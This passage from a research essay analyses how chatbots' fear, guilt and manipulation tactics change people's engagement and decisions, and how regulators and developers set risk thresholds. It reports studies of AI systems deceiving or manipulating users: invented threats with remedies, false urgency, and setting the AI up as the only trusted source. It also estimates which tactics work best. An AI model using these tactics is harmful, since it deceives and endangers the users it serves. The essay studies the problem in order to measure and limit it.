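All five manipulative replies increased both the number of messages people sent and how long they stayed. The widely quoted claim that the replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers only to messages sent after the missing-out reply. That reply added 3.37 messages, a little over 14 times the neutral group's average of 0.23, and kept people about 82 seconds longer. The emotional neglect reply added less than one message and about 26 seconds.

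Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure clearly increased the intention to stop using the app, but the missing-out and premature exit replies did not. Participants rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and made the milder tactics look harmless by comparison.

A second chat experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the missing-out reply after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The reply worked about equally well after both, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a relationship with the chatbot. The effect of guilt appeals might, but the experiment did not test them.

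### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the first chat experiment, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling accounted for.

Curiosity helped explain why people sent more messages, wrote more words and stayed longer after the missing-out reply. After the emotional neglect reply, curiosity had the opposite effect, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed needy made people less interested in what it would say next. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase.

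These estimates are weaker evidence than the effects in the table, because nobody assigned the feelings at random and participants rated them only after the conversation. Someone who had just spent a minute arguing with Jessie might remember being angrier at the start than they were.

The transcripts suggest that politeness was another reason. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. Overall, 42.8% of these participants answered politely and only 14.8% reacted negatively. Even after the restraint reply, polite answers (43.5%) were more common than negative ones (32.6%). One participant responded to Jessie's repeated pleas with reassurance. The mediation analysis did not include politeness, so it may have attributed some of politeness's effect to anger.

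Suspicion may protect people from the most effective tactic. The abstract of an April 2026 talk by De Freitas, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reports that curiosity drives less engagement among people who perceive manipulative intent.

### When arguing back counts as success

Reactance usually makes a message slightly less persuasive, but in this experiment, anger went with more of the behaviour the chatbot was trying to produce. This is because the experiment counted objections as engagement. People can restore their freedom to leave by closing the chat, but many object first. One participant rejected everything Jessie had asked for by writing, "You can't stop me".

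Of the participants who kept writing, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. Anger explained extra messages but not extra time, which is also consistent with short objections that take only a few seconds to type.

The same applies to Anna, who answered the savings chatbot's warning with objections. If the company measures messages, the warning worked, even though she didn't switch funds. Resistance can therefore raise one outcome and lower another in the same conversation, and an evaluator who treats engagement as agreement will wrongly conclude that the warning persuaded Anna.

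In Cho and colleagues' survey, smokers who felt more reactance to the warnings were also more likely to say that the warnings had stopped them from having a cigarette. Cho and colleagues suggest that irritation was a sign of concern about smoking. The resemblance to the app experiment is only superficial, because an irritated reply was itself the outcome there, while forgoing a cigarette is not a way of arguing with a warning.

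A company that looks only at message counts or session length could also miss that it is losing users. The restraint reply kept people in the chat about 47 seconds longer on average, but in another experiment, different people who read about the reply were much more inclined to abandon the app. Neither experiment tracked whether participants later used a companion app less.

### Money, health and relationships

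Staying in a chat is a very small decision. Jessie's users risked nothing by remaining for another minute, and had said goodbye only because the experiment required it. A saver who moves money has to act, may lose money, and can take time to decide. The large effect of the missing-out reply (d = 1.31 for messages) is therefore poor evidence that a similar message would get someone to switch funds or stop a treatment.

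The experiments may also understate some effects. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, whereas about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to earlier research by De Freitas. An appeal to guilt might affect those users far more, particularly if it was about seeing friends less or leaving a partner. The experiments included no teenagers, a group De Freitas and colleagues single out for future research.

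An audit with simulated users can show that an app tries to keep people talking, but not what real people later decide about their savings, health or relationships. Longer conversations might give a chatbot more opportunities to influence those decisions, but neither the audit nor the experiments tested this.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested defences against manipulative tactics with 150 people in live conversations with an AI. Its results suggest that recognising a tactic and resisting it may be separate outcomes, so users who recognise that a chatbot is using fear to influence them may still comply.

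Neither that experiment nor the charity experiment in *The Bots of Persuasion* observed people using an assistant for their own purposes. To learn how frightening replies from deployed assistants affect users' decisions, researchers would need to link those replies to later records, such as bank transfers or missed appointments. They would also need to compare these users with similar users who received calm replies.

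## What to expect from each fear tactic

The older experiments can guide predictions about chatbots only if their results from leaflets and films also hold for conversations. The size of the effect could differ because a chatbot can reply, its threats may be false, its advice may harm the person who takes it, and people may already trust it.

### Whether the older evidence transfers

#### A conversation instead of a single message

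A conversation with a chatbot should persuade more than a leaflet, because the chatbot can answer objections and supply a remedy when the user asks for one. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this for political arguments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model, and others talked to that model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

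If dialogue strengthened fear appeals as much, their average effect would rise from 0.29 to between 0.41 and 0.44. But these conversations could run to ten turns, so some of the gain may have come from users hearing more arguments rather than from the model adapting to them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' persuasiveness relative to humans did not differ significantly between eight studies of single messages and four of conversations. But humans may also gain from dialogue, so conversation could still make models more persuasive. The direct comparison of the two formats is better evidence that it does.

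#### Threats that may be false

Public health campaigns mostly describe real dangers. An invented danger should persuade less if people can tell it is invented, but facts don't limit how severe or personal a chatbot can make it.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although about 91% of the theories were false.

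Accurate arguments were more likely to change beliefs by a large amount. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A saver may need a change that large before moving their money. A false threat should therefore change beliefs almost as much on average as a true one, but it may have less effect on major decisions.

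#### Advice that harms the person who takes it

People will probably resist harmful advice when they can see the harm, but often they can't. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot moved investors almost as far towards the worse provider as towards the better one.

Harmful advice may be easier to recognise in personal matters than in financial ones. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people kept an initially good choice in 29.9% of emotional dilemmas but only 12.6% of financial ones. The researchers suggest that people rely more on their own intuition about emotional problems, whereas a frightened saver may have little intuition about funds.

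#### An assistant people already trust

Trust should make a warning more persuasive, and several studies are consistent with this. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 5.4 points wider for each additional standard deviation of trust in AI. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so frequent use is not the same as trust. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, people who found the chatbot trustworthy and competent were more likely to donate. In *AI Watchdog*, trust in AI correlated at 0.22 with following steered recommendations. None of these studies assigned trust at random, so trusting people may simply be easier to persuade.

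Openly commercial motives don't seem to remove the effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of shoppers chose a product the chatbot was promoting even when the product was labeled "Sponsored". About 20% would have done so by chance. Nobody has compared people's responses to the same frightening message from a health agency and from their usual assistant, which would settle the question.

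These differences suggest the older averages are more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much a frightening conversation influences people. But those averages often compare a frightening message with no message. A calm chatbot already persuades people, so the added effect of fear is smaller.

### Six tactics

The predictions below cover how much each tactic adds to the effect of a calm reply with the same recommendation, when the user has something at stake. Nobody has measured these effects directly, so the ranges start from the closest experimental results and rely on judgement for the rest.

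#### A threat with an easy, immediate remedy

This tactic should move people towards the advice, with a d of 0.2 to 0.5. The best starting estimate is 0.31, from the six studies that measured behaviour and gave people a remedy they could believe in. If dialogue increased this effect as much as it increased the effect of political arguments, d would be between 0.44 and 0.47. The range extends down to 0.2 because a calm conversation may already produce much of the effect.

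If half of savers would switch funds after a calm reply, a frightening version should raise that to between 59% and 71%. If only 5% would switch, it should raise that to between 7% and about 12%. This prediction assumes the remedy is easy. Frightening pictures did not increase vaccination in Nigeria, where people had to go to a clinic to be vaccinated.

People who resist will probably question the remedy, for example by asking about the fund's fees. Confidence in the prediction is moderate because randomised experiments on behaviour support it, but none used a chatbot. The prediction would be wrong if frightened users who believed in the remedy chose it no more often than calm ones, and the confidence interval for the difference stayed below 0.1. If fear added nothing, an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this on a rating scale.

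#### A threat without a remedy

A warning without a remedy should have less effect than one with a remedy. Its effect could range from −0.3 to 0.2, moving people away from the advice or toward it. I am moderately confident that it will be weaker, but I have low confidence that it will drive anyone away from the advice.

A survey of 326 people in Japan fits the first part. In *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked them about a tip for using hand sanitiser during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who thought the tip was workable were more likely to intend to follow it, but those who saw the disease as a greater threat were not significantly more likely to. Everyone surveyed was offered a remedy, so the study can't show what happens without one.

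People who resist are likely to do so through avoidance or denial. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who feel unable to stop texting and persuade themselves that they can text safely. A saver might similarly decide that their own shares are safe.

Users can ask for a remedy that the warning leaves out, so an evaluator should judge the whole conversation. The prediction would fail if people who doubted every remedy still acted more often after a warning without a remedy than after a calm reply, with the interval for the difference entirely above 0.2.

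#### False urgency

A false deadline should make people decide faster and check less. Its effect on what they decide is much less certain, with an expected size between −0.1 and 0.2.

Fear appeals have an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and an estimated effect of 0.14 on behaviour. A deadline that made people act on their intentions at once could close this gap, adding up to 0.17 to the effect on behaviour. But a commanding tone reduces a fear appeal's effect by between 0.10 and 0.16, so if a chatbot presses the user to hurry, the resulting irritation could cancel most of that gain.

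There is little direct evidence on urgency. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* compared versions of an interactive story about alcohol in which organ damage appeared either after one night of drinking or after months of it. The timing did not significantly change how the reader's control over the story related to self-efficacy. However, the trial tested only how soon a harm arrives, not how soon an offer ends. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative agent used urgency too rarely for the results to show its effect.

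Confidence in this prediction is therefore low. Users will probably resist by becoming annoyed or suspicious. The main part of the prediction would be wrong if people given a false deadline took as long to decide as people without one and consulted as many outside sources.

#### Fear of missing out, or of losing the relationship

Tempting a user with something they might miss should keep them in the chat longer but have little effect on a decision about money or health. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the missing-out reply increased how long people stayed (d = 1.02) more than the needy reply did (d = 0.38).

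The missing-out reply seems to work largely through curiosity, which it raised by 15 to 18 points out of 100 in the second chat experiment, so its effect should fade once the chatbot reveals what it was holding back. A reasonable estimate of its effect is a d of 0.5 to 1.0 on staying in a chat (moderate confidence) and 0 to 0.1 on a consequential choice (low confidence). Few users will resist, since the reply made people no more likely to criticise the app to others. Curiosity would be the wrong explanation if users stayed just as long when the chatbot revealed the information immediately.

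A suggestion that leaving will damage the relationship should have a smaller effect on whether strangers stay, with a d of about 0.2 to 0.4, and should provoke more anger. The needy reply raised people's intention to speak badly of the app by a d of 1.00. The tactic's effect on consequential choices might be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.2.

Users who are attached to an AI could react very differently to a threat to end the relationship. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to do so, signs that the user had actually been affected were more common when the user was more attached to the AI. Confidence in the prediction is low because attachment was not randomly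 assigned and the study did not examine threats to end a relationship. The prediction would fail if attached users left as readily after such a threat as after a neutral goodbye.

#### Making the AI seem the only safe source

A chatbot can make a user afraid of others, such as a partner or a bank, or make them doubt their own judgement. Either could leave the chatbot as the only adviser they trust. The expected effect on a single choice is 0 to 0.3, and repeated conversations could have a larger effect. The more important outcome is whether the user stops asking anyone else for advice.

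Akbulut and colleagues found that maligning others and raising doubts about the user's surroundings were associated with more belief change in policy conversations, though they did not randomise these cues. Shankaran and colleagues define fear speech as communication that portrays a group or institution as a threat to evoke fear. They note that it often escapes moderation on social media because it looks more civil than hate speech. An evaluator who searches transcripts for abuse could miss it for the same reason.

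The Claude conversations suggest how this can begin. In some of them, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or governments were persecuting them. In others, it declared a partner abusive or manipulative based only on the user's account. It most often did this by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. Most of the patterns Sharma and colleagues identified in beliefs about reality grew more extreme as the conversation went on.

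About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. These rates cover far more than fear tactics, so they are upper limits on how often this tactic occurred. A test with simulated users who are never suspicious of anyone would probably find almost no cases.

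Users who already share the suspicion will probably resist very little. In *AI Watchdog*, people flagged only 4.0% of replies that excessively flattered or agreed with them, and followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with those replies. Direct attacks on the user's judgement will probably provoke more anger, except perhaps in people with little confidence. When Sabour and colleagues gave people financial dilemmas, those with lower self-esteem switched to harmful options more often.

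Confidence in this prediction is low because nobody has tested the tactic in a randomised experiment. The prediction would be wrong if users exposed to the tactic consulted friends and professionals as often as other users did, and followed the chatbot's later advice no more often.

#### Fear that rises turn after turn

Each further increase in alarm should have less effect than the one before, and eventually none. A series of increasingly frightening replies should change the choice by between −0.2 and 0.2 compared with a single frightening reply. This range is close to the result from comparing the highest level of depicted fear with the middle level, where the average difference was about zero.

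Repetition alone does not seem to help much. Half of the participants in the survey by Yang and colleagues had read the sanitiser tip one to three days earlier, and the second reading had no significant effect on how effective they thought it was or how likely they thought they were to catch COVID-19. The tip was mild, so this result is weak evidence about mounting fear. *‘Cough and sneeze into your elbow’*, a field study of messages about respiratory viruses, found that men's intentions were highest after one or two exposures, while women's were higher after more. It suggests that men may show more reactance, but the study did not establish this.

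People who resist increasingly dire warnings will probably tire of them and then leave, so evaluators need to count everyone who received the first warning. Suppose 100 savers receive such warnings, and 40 close the app before the end without moving any money. If 36 of the remaining 60 switch funds, the success rate is 60% among completed conversations but only 36% among all savers.

Confidence in this prediction is low because a chatbot could also raise fear and then relieve it with a remedy, which Shen and Dillard's work suggests may be more persuasive than steady alarm. The prediction would be wrong if, counting people who left, switching kept rising with each added warning until the series beat a single warning by clearly more than 0.2.

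#### The predictions together

The table gives effects on a consequential choice unless it says otherwise.

| Tactic | Expected effect (d) | Likely resistance | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with an easy remedy | 0.2 to 0.5 | Questions about the remedy | Moderate | Gain below 0.1 among people who believe in the remedy |
| Threat without a remedy | −0.3 to 0.2 | Avoidance, denial | Moderate that it is weaker, low that it backfires | Gain above 0.2 among people who see no remedy |
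| False urgency | −0.1 to 0.2, with faster decisions | Annoyance, suspicion | Low | No change in speed or checking |
| Fear of missing out | 0 to 0.1; 0.5 to 1.0 for staying in the chat | Little | Low for choices, moderate for staying | Users stay as long when nothing is withheld |
| Fear of losing the relationship | −0.1 to 0.2; 0.2 to 0.4 for staying | Anger, leaving the app | Low | Attached users leave as readily as after a neutral goodbye |
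| AI as the only safe source | 0 to 0.3, perhaps more with repetition | Little from users who are already suspicious | Low | Users consult others as often and defer no more |
| Rising fear | −0.2 to 0.2 compared with one warning | Fatigue, leaving | Low | Each added warning increases switching, with leavers counted |

### How guilt compares with fear

Companion apps and manipulative chatbots use guilt as well as fear, and experiments have studied guilt separately. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies, with 7,512 people in total, and found an average effect of 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28), measured as Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

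The overall figure for guilt appeals is not directly comparable with the 0.29 for fear, because it also averages in outcomes such as how guilty people felt. On intentions alone, guilt appeals had an effect of 0.29, almost as much as fear appeals. On behaviour, they had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.27 for fear, but only 14 results measured behaviour, so the gap is uncertain. Guilt appeals raised guilt by only 0.46, whereas fear appeals raised fear by 1.00. The effect on behaviour may be weaker because the messages didn't make people feel very guilty, rather than because guilt is a weak motive.

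Blame seems to make guilt less persuasive. Messages that held the recipient responsible for someone's suffering had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for messages that only described the suffering. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may not accept responsibility just because a message says they are responsible. A chatbot that accuses a user of abandoning it should therefore be less persuasive than one that describes a stranger's hardship and asks for a donation.

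Like fear appeals, guilt appeals also seem to need to offer a remedy to work. Messages that recommended a way to make amends had an average effect of 0.22, compared with −0.20 for those that did not. But only three studies lacked such a recommendation, and the difference was no longer significant once Peng and colleagues adjusted for other features of the messages.

Guilt might still work better coming from a chatbot than from a poster. Asking people to recall or imagine something they felt guilty about had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.19 for written or visual messages, although this difference, too, disappeared after adjustment. A chatbot can ask such questions, and one that remembers past conversations can bring up particular incidents. The average effect was only slightly larger when the victim was someone in a personal relationship with the person (0.20) than when the victim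 was a stranger (0.15), which gives little support to the idea that guilt will work much better on users who are attached to the chatbot.

The effect of guilt may not last. It averaged 0.21 immediately, 0.13 within a week and −0.03 after that, though the last figure comes from a single study. A guilt tactic should therefore be most dangerous when the user can act at once, for example by making a payment.

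### When the AI supplies both the danger and the remedy

Suppose the savings chatbot invents both the crash and the record of the fund that it says will protect the user. The user now believes that the harm is severe and likely, that the fund would prevent it, and that switching is easy. Every theory that predicts a warning with a remedy will work also predicts that this one will, because the predictions depend on what people believe, whether or not the crash and the fund's record are real.

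The usual advice to campaigners doesn't protect against deception either, because the invented message would pass the pilot test that Peters and colleagues recommend. An evaluator who saw a clear remedy as a sign of responsible communication would credit the chatbot for the very part of the message that makes the deception work.

People may not learn from experience that a danger was invented. If no crash comes, the saver has lost nothing obvious and may feel that switching was prudent. A false remedy for a real danger can be worse, because it may stop people from looking for a remedy that works. For example, a patient reassured by a useless supplement might put off seeing a doctor. According to the stage model, frightened people judge arguments for a remedy generously, so the chatbot may not need to make the false remedy sound convincing.

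The expected effect is 0.2 to 0.5, the same as for any threat with an easy remedy. Research by Costello and colleagues supports the assumption that invented threats work almost as well as real ones, at least for changing beliefs. Their participants believed fabricated evidence, and in the first experiment they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Across all four experiments, however, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the model that argued against the theories slightly higher.

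Requiring the model to tell the truth helps only partly. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. Part of the difference came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it could still mislead people by stating true facts without their context. The savings chatbot could do this by describing real crashes and the fund's best years without mentioning its losses, and a check of each sentence would find nothing false.

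Correction worked very well in these experiments. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But every participant received the correction immediately. A saver may move the money before seeing a correction, or may not believe it if the chatbot has taught them to distrust banks and newspapers. False urgency and the "only safe source" tactic are therefore more dangerous when combined with an invented threat than their own small effects suggest.

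Users are unlikely to notice manipulation without help. In *AI Watchdog*, 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative reply, but warnings during the conversation cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, and those who saw its tactics and incentives explained as they talked shifted their beliefs 78% less towards that aim. Neither experiment used invented dangers, so warnings and explanations could be less effective for someone who is frightened and thinks they have found a way out.

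Researchers could test this directly by giving people an imaginary portfolio and randomly varying whether the danger and the remedy were real, while keeping the wording equally alarming. They would need to correct every false claim afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did. If the false versions persuaded clearly fewer people than the true ones, users would have some natural protection that the theories leave out.

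## Setting risk thresholds for fear tactics

A risk threshold is the point at which a developer must change or withhold a model, or a regulator can step in. An estimate of persuasive effect isn't enough to set that point. A tactic with a d of 0.3 does far more damage if it gets people to abandon a treatment than if it gets them to watch one more film. Whoever sets the threshold also needs to know how many people will encounter the tactic, how many would have made the choice anyway, and how much the choice could harm them.

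### Significant harm in EU law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists banned practices, has applied since February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the article's ban on manipulation into four elements. First, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Second, the objective or effect of these techniques is to materially distort behaviour. Third, they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides differently than they otherwise would have. Fourth, significant harm to that person or someone else is reasonably likely.

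Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a system can violate the ban even if no human intended to deceive anyone. This closes a loophole for companion apps, since outsiders don't know whether developers wanted their chatbots to plead with departing users. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a further condition. The ban applies to companies that deploy a system as well as those that provide it.

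If the savings chatbot invents a crash and steers people into a fund that loses them thousands, it probably meets every condition of the ban. If the fund does well, the deception is just as bad, but significant harm is harder to show. A companion app that uses guilt to keep someone chatting for another half-minute probably falls outside the ban too, unless the extra time adds up to more serious harm.

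A companion rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the two rules as complementary, and both require that significant harm be reasonably likely. A chatbot that frightens people in debt into taking a ruinous loan could break Article 5(1)(b). Loneliness and attachment to a chatbot are not listed, so a lawyer would have to argue that they fall into one of the three categories.

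The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary code for developers of large models, takes a different approach. Signatories must assess harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code sets no numerical limit, so each company decides how much risk it will accept and explains why.

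### What companies treat as too much

Google DeepMind has published the most explicit company threshold for manipulation. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it.

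Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level as a warning that a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, compared with a version of the task without AI. Gemini 3 Pro had the same maximum, and neither model reached the alert threshold.

The model card doesn't state what odds ratio would have triggered the alert. A ratio of 3.6 is equivalent to a d of 0.71 and would raise the share of people who hold a belief from 10% to 29%. The alert threshold is therefore either higher than that or also depends on other evidence. The maximum ratio also depends on what evaluators compare the model with. More persuasive comparison cards would have lowered the ratio of 4.76 that Akbulut and colleagues found in finance, without making the model safer.

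Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges process harm but explains that the company's framework counts only outcome harm because it is about capabilities. The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model against others. That category is a poor fit for an assistant that frightens its own users without anyone asking it to.

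The difference affects how much risk the company will accept. Under the framework, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, since releasing another model would then add little risk. That reasoning applies when a fraudster could switch to another model. But a saver whose own assistant frightens them is no safer because a worse assistant exists elsewhere.

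The framework now has a lower tier of "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but less than severe, but the tier doesn't cover manipulation. A fear tactic that costs many people a few hundred dollars each could therefore do real damage without reaching any level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tier but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Independent testing can improve that accountability, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, includes external testing in its chapter on manipulation.

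Other developers have treated persuasion less consistently. OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that the rating relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the messages were, which rarely matches how much messages change minds. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to other policies, such as its usage rules. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but set no threshold, saying that researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. By signing the Code of Practice in 2025, both companies agreed to assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the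 dual-use capabilities the company tests.

None of these rules translates an effect size into a number of people harmed.

### From an effect size to changed decisions

At the average effect of a fear appeal, d = 0.29, the odds ratio is e^(1.81 × 0.29), or about 1.69. Suppose 10% of savers would switch to a bad fund without a fear appeal. The odds of switching are then 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. An average fear appeal would raise the odds to 0.111 × 1.69, or 0.188, so 0.188 / 1.188, or 15.8%, of savers would switch.

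To find out how many participants an experiment needs to detect that change, let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For savers, the bracket is 0.090 + 0.133 and the difference is 0.058, which gives about 520 people per group. The table repeats both calculations for other base rates.

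| Would choose it anyway | After a frightening message | Extra decisions per 1,000 people | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.8% | 128 | 230 |
| 10% | 15.8% | 58 | 520 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 7 | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.7 | 44,000 |

The worst decisions tend to be in the lower rows, because few people would stop a vital medicine or hand over their life savings without being pushed. Experiments are also least able to study these decisions. Even if Akbulut and colleagues had used all 10,101 participants to compare just two groups, they could only just have detected a rise from 1% to 1.7%.

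The same figures complicate the legal test of whether a person would have decided otherwise. Out of 1,000 savers who get the frightening message, 158 switch, compared with 100 who would have switched without it. If the message deterred nobody from switching, it accounts for 58 of the 158 switches, or 37%. At a base rate of 1% the share is 40%, and with an odds ratio of 1.69 it never exceeds 41%. So for any one saver who switched and lost money, the message more likely than not made no difference, even though it clearly harmed the group. A regulator would do better to look for causation in a randomised comparison than in one customer's transcript.

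### Exposure and acceptance

A message also has to reach people before it can change their minds. Chen and colleagues apply this point to political campaigns, using political scientist John Zaller's older model, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Most chatbot studies measure only acceptance, because the participants are paid to take part.

In two experiments with a total of 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, both raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

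They then estimated the cost of persuading people with a chatbot. Spending $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to it produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If each conversation has a 5% chance of winning a lasting supporter, a supporter costs $74. Paying people to talk cut that to between $48 and $53. Video advertisements cost $100 per supporter but were far easier to scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, only 73 wrote two or more messages to the chatbot.

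The price comparison depends heavily on how much of an effect measured in a survey is assumed to survive in the real world. The calculation used 1% for videos and 100% for chatbots. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate the figure for videos, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. At that median, a supporter gained through videos would cost about $7, and the chatbot would look expensive. The separation of exposure from acceptance is more reliable than the prices.

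For an assistant that people already use, exposure costs almost nothing, because the user starts the conversation. What limits exposure is how often the model uses the tactic. The framework then becomes:

extra harmful decisions = people facing the choice × share who receive the tactic × rise in the share who choose badly

expected harm = extra harmful decisions × average harm per decision

Suppose a million savers a year ask the chatbot whether to move their money, and it falsely warns 2% of them, or 20,000 people, of a crash. If 10% of those people would have switched to the bad fund anyway, the false warning leads about 1,160 more to switch. If each of these extra switchers loses $500, the total loss is $580,000.

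Now suppose a million people ask about a medicine they take, and the chatbot frightens 2% of them, or 20,000 people, with an invented side effect. If 1% of those 20,000 would have stopped taking it anyway, about 136 more people stop. If one in 20 of those 136 ends up in hospital, the tactic causes about seven admissions. The effect size, d, is 0.29 in both cases, so both would fall on the same side of any threshold based on d.

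Several of these inputs are very uncertain. Applying the experts' median discount to the savings example would cut the 1,160 extra switches to about 160, and their extreme answers would give 12 and 700. But the experts were thinking about ads shown before YouTube videos, which viewers often ignore. Someone who has asked for advice is paying attention, so the discount for an assistant should be smaller. How quickly fear fades also matters less when people can act at once. A saver who switches within a minute does so long before the fear wears off, but a patient who has to wait three weeks for an appointment may calm down first.

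### Counting tactics or measuring effects

A threshold on propensity limits how often a model uses certain tactics, and a threshold on persuasive effect limits how far the model changes what people believe or do, so a model can meet one threshold and exceed the other.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* for measuring models' propensity to attempt persuasion. They had models try to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom, and used another model to judge whether each reply attempted persuasion. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics.

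Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google DeepMind had found that the same Gemini model was below its alert threshold for manipulation. Both findings can be correct because the first concerns what the model will try when asked, and the second concerns how well it succeeds on policy, investments and supplements. King notes that the company separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism.

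Kowal and colleagues give several reasons to count attempts. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to see how many people a chatbot recruits into terrorism. Even a very low success rate would be serious for such crimes. An attempt that seems to fail may also leave someone with a doubt, or work on a vulnerable person the experiment didn't include.

A study can miss rare cases of severe harm. If none of 3,000 participants comes to severe harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3 / 3,000, or one in 1,000. Among a million users, there could be up to 1,000 severe cases. A threshold based on effects also leaves out people whom a chatbot deceives without changing their decision, or whose bad decision turns out well by luck.

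Someone who prefers to measure effects can answer that other policies deal with process harm, and that companies can monitor for rare cases after release, as Google DeepMind's framework provides. But monitoring depends largely on somebody noticing a problem, and in the *AI Watchdog* experiment four out of five people didn't flag any manipulative replies. The idea that failed attempts do hidden damage is also weak because no experiment could refute it, and an evaluator who accepted it without limits could ban any tactic.

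The main objection to counting fear tactics is that the count includes honest warnings. A detector for frightening language will flag advice to call an ambulance for chest pain. Developers could lower the count by making their models play down real emergencies, which might kill people.

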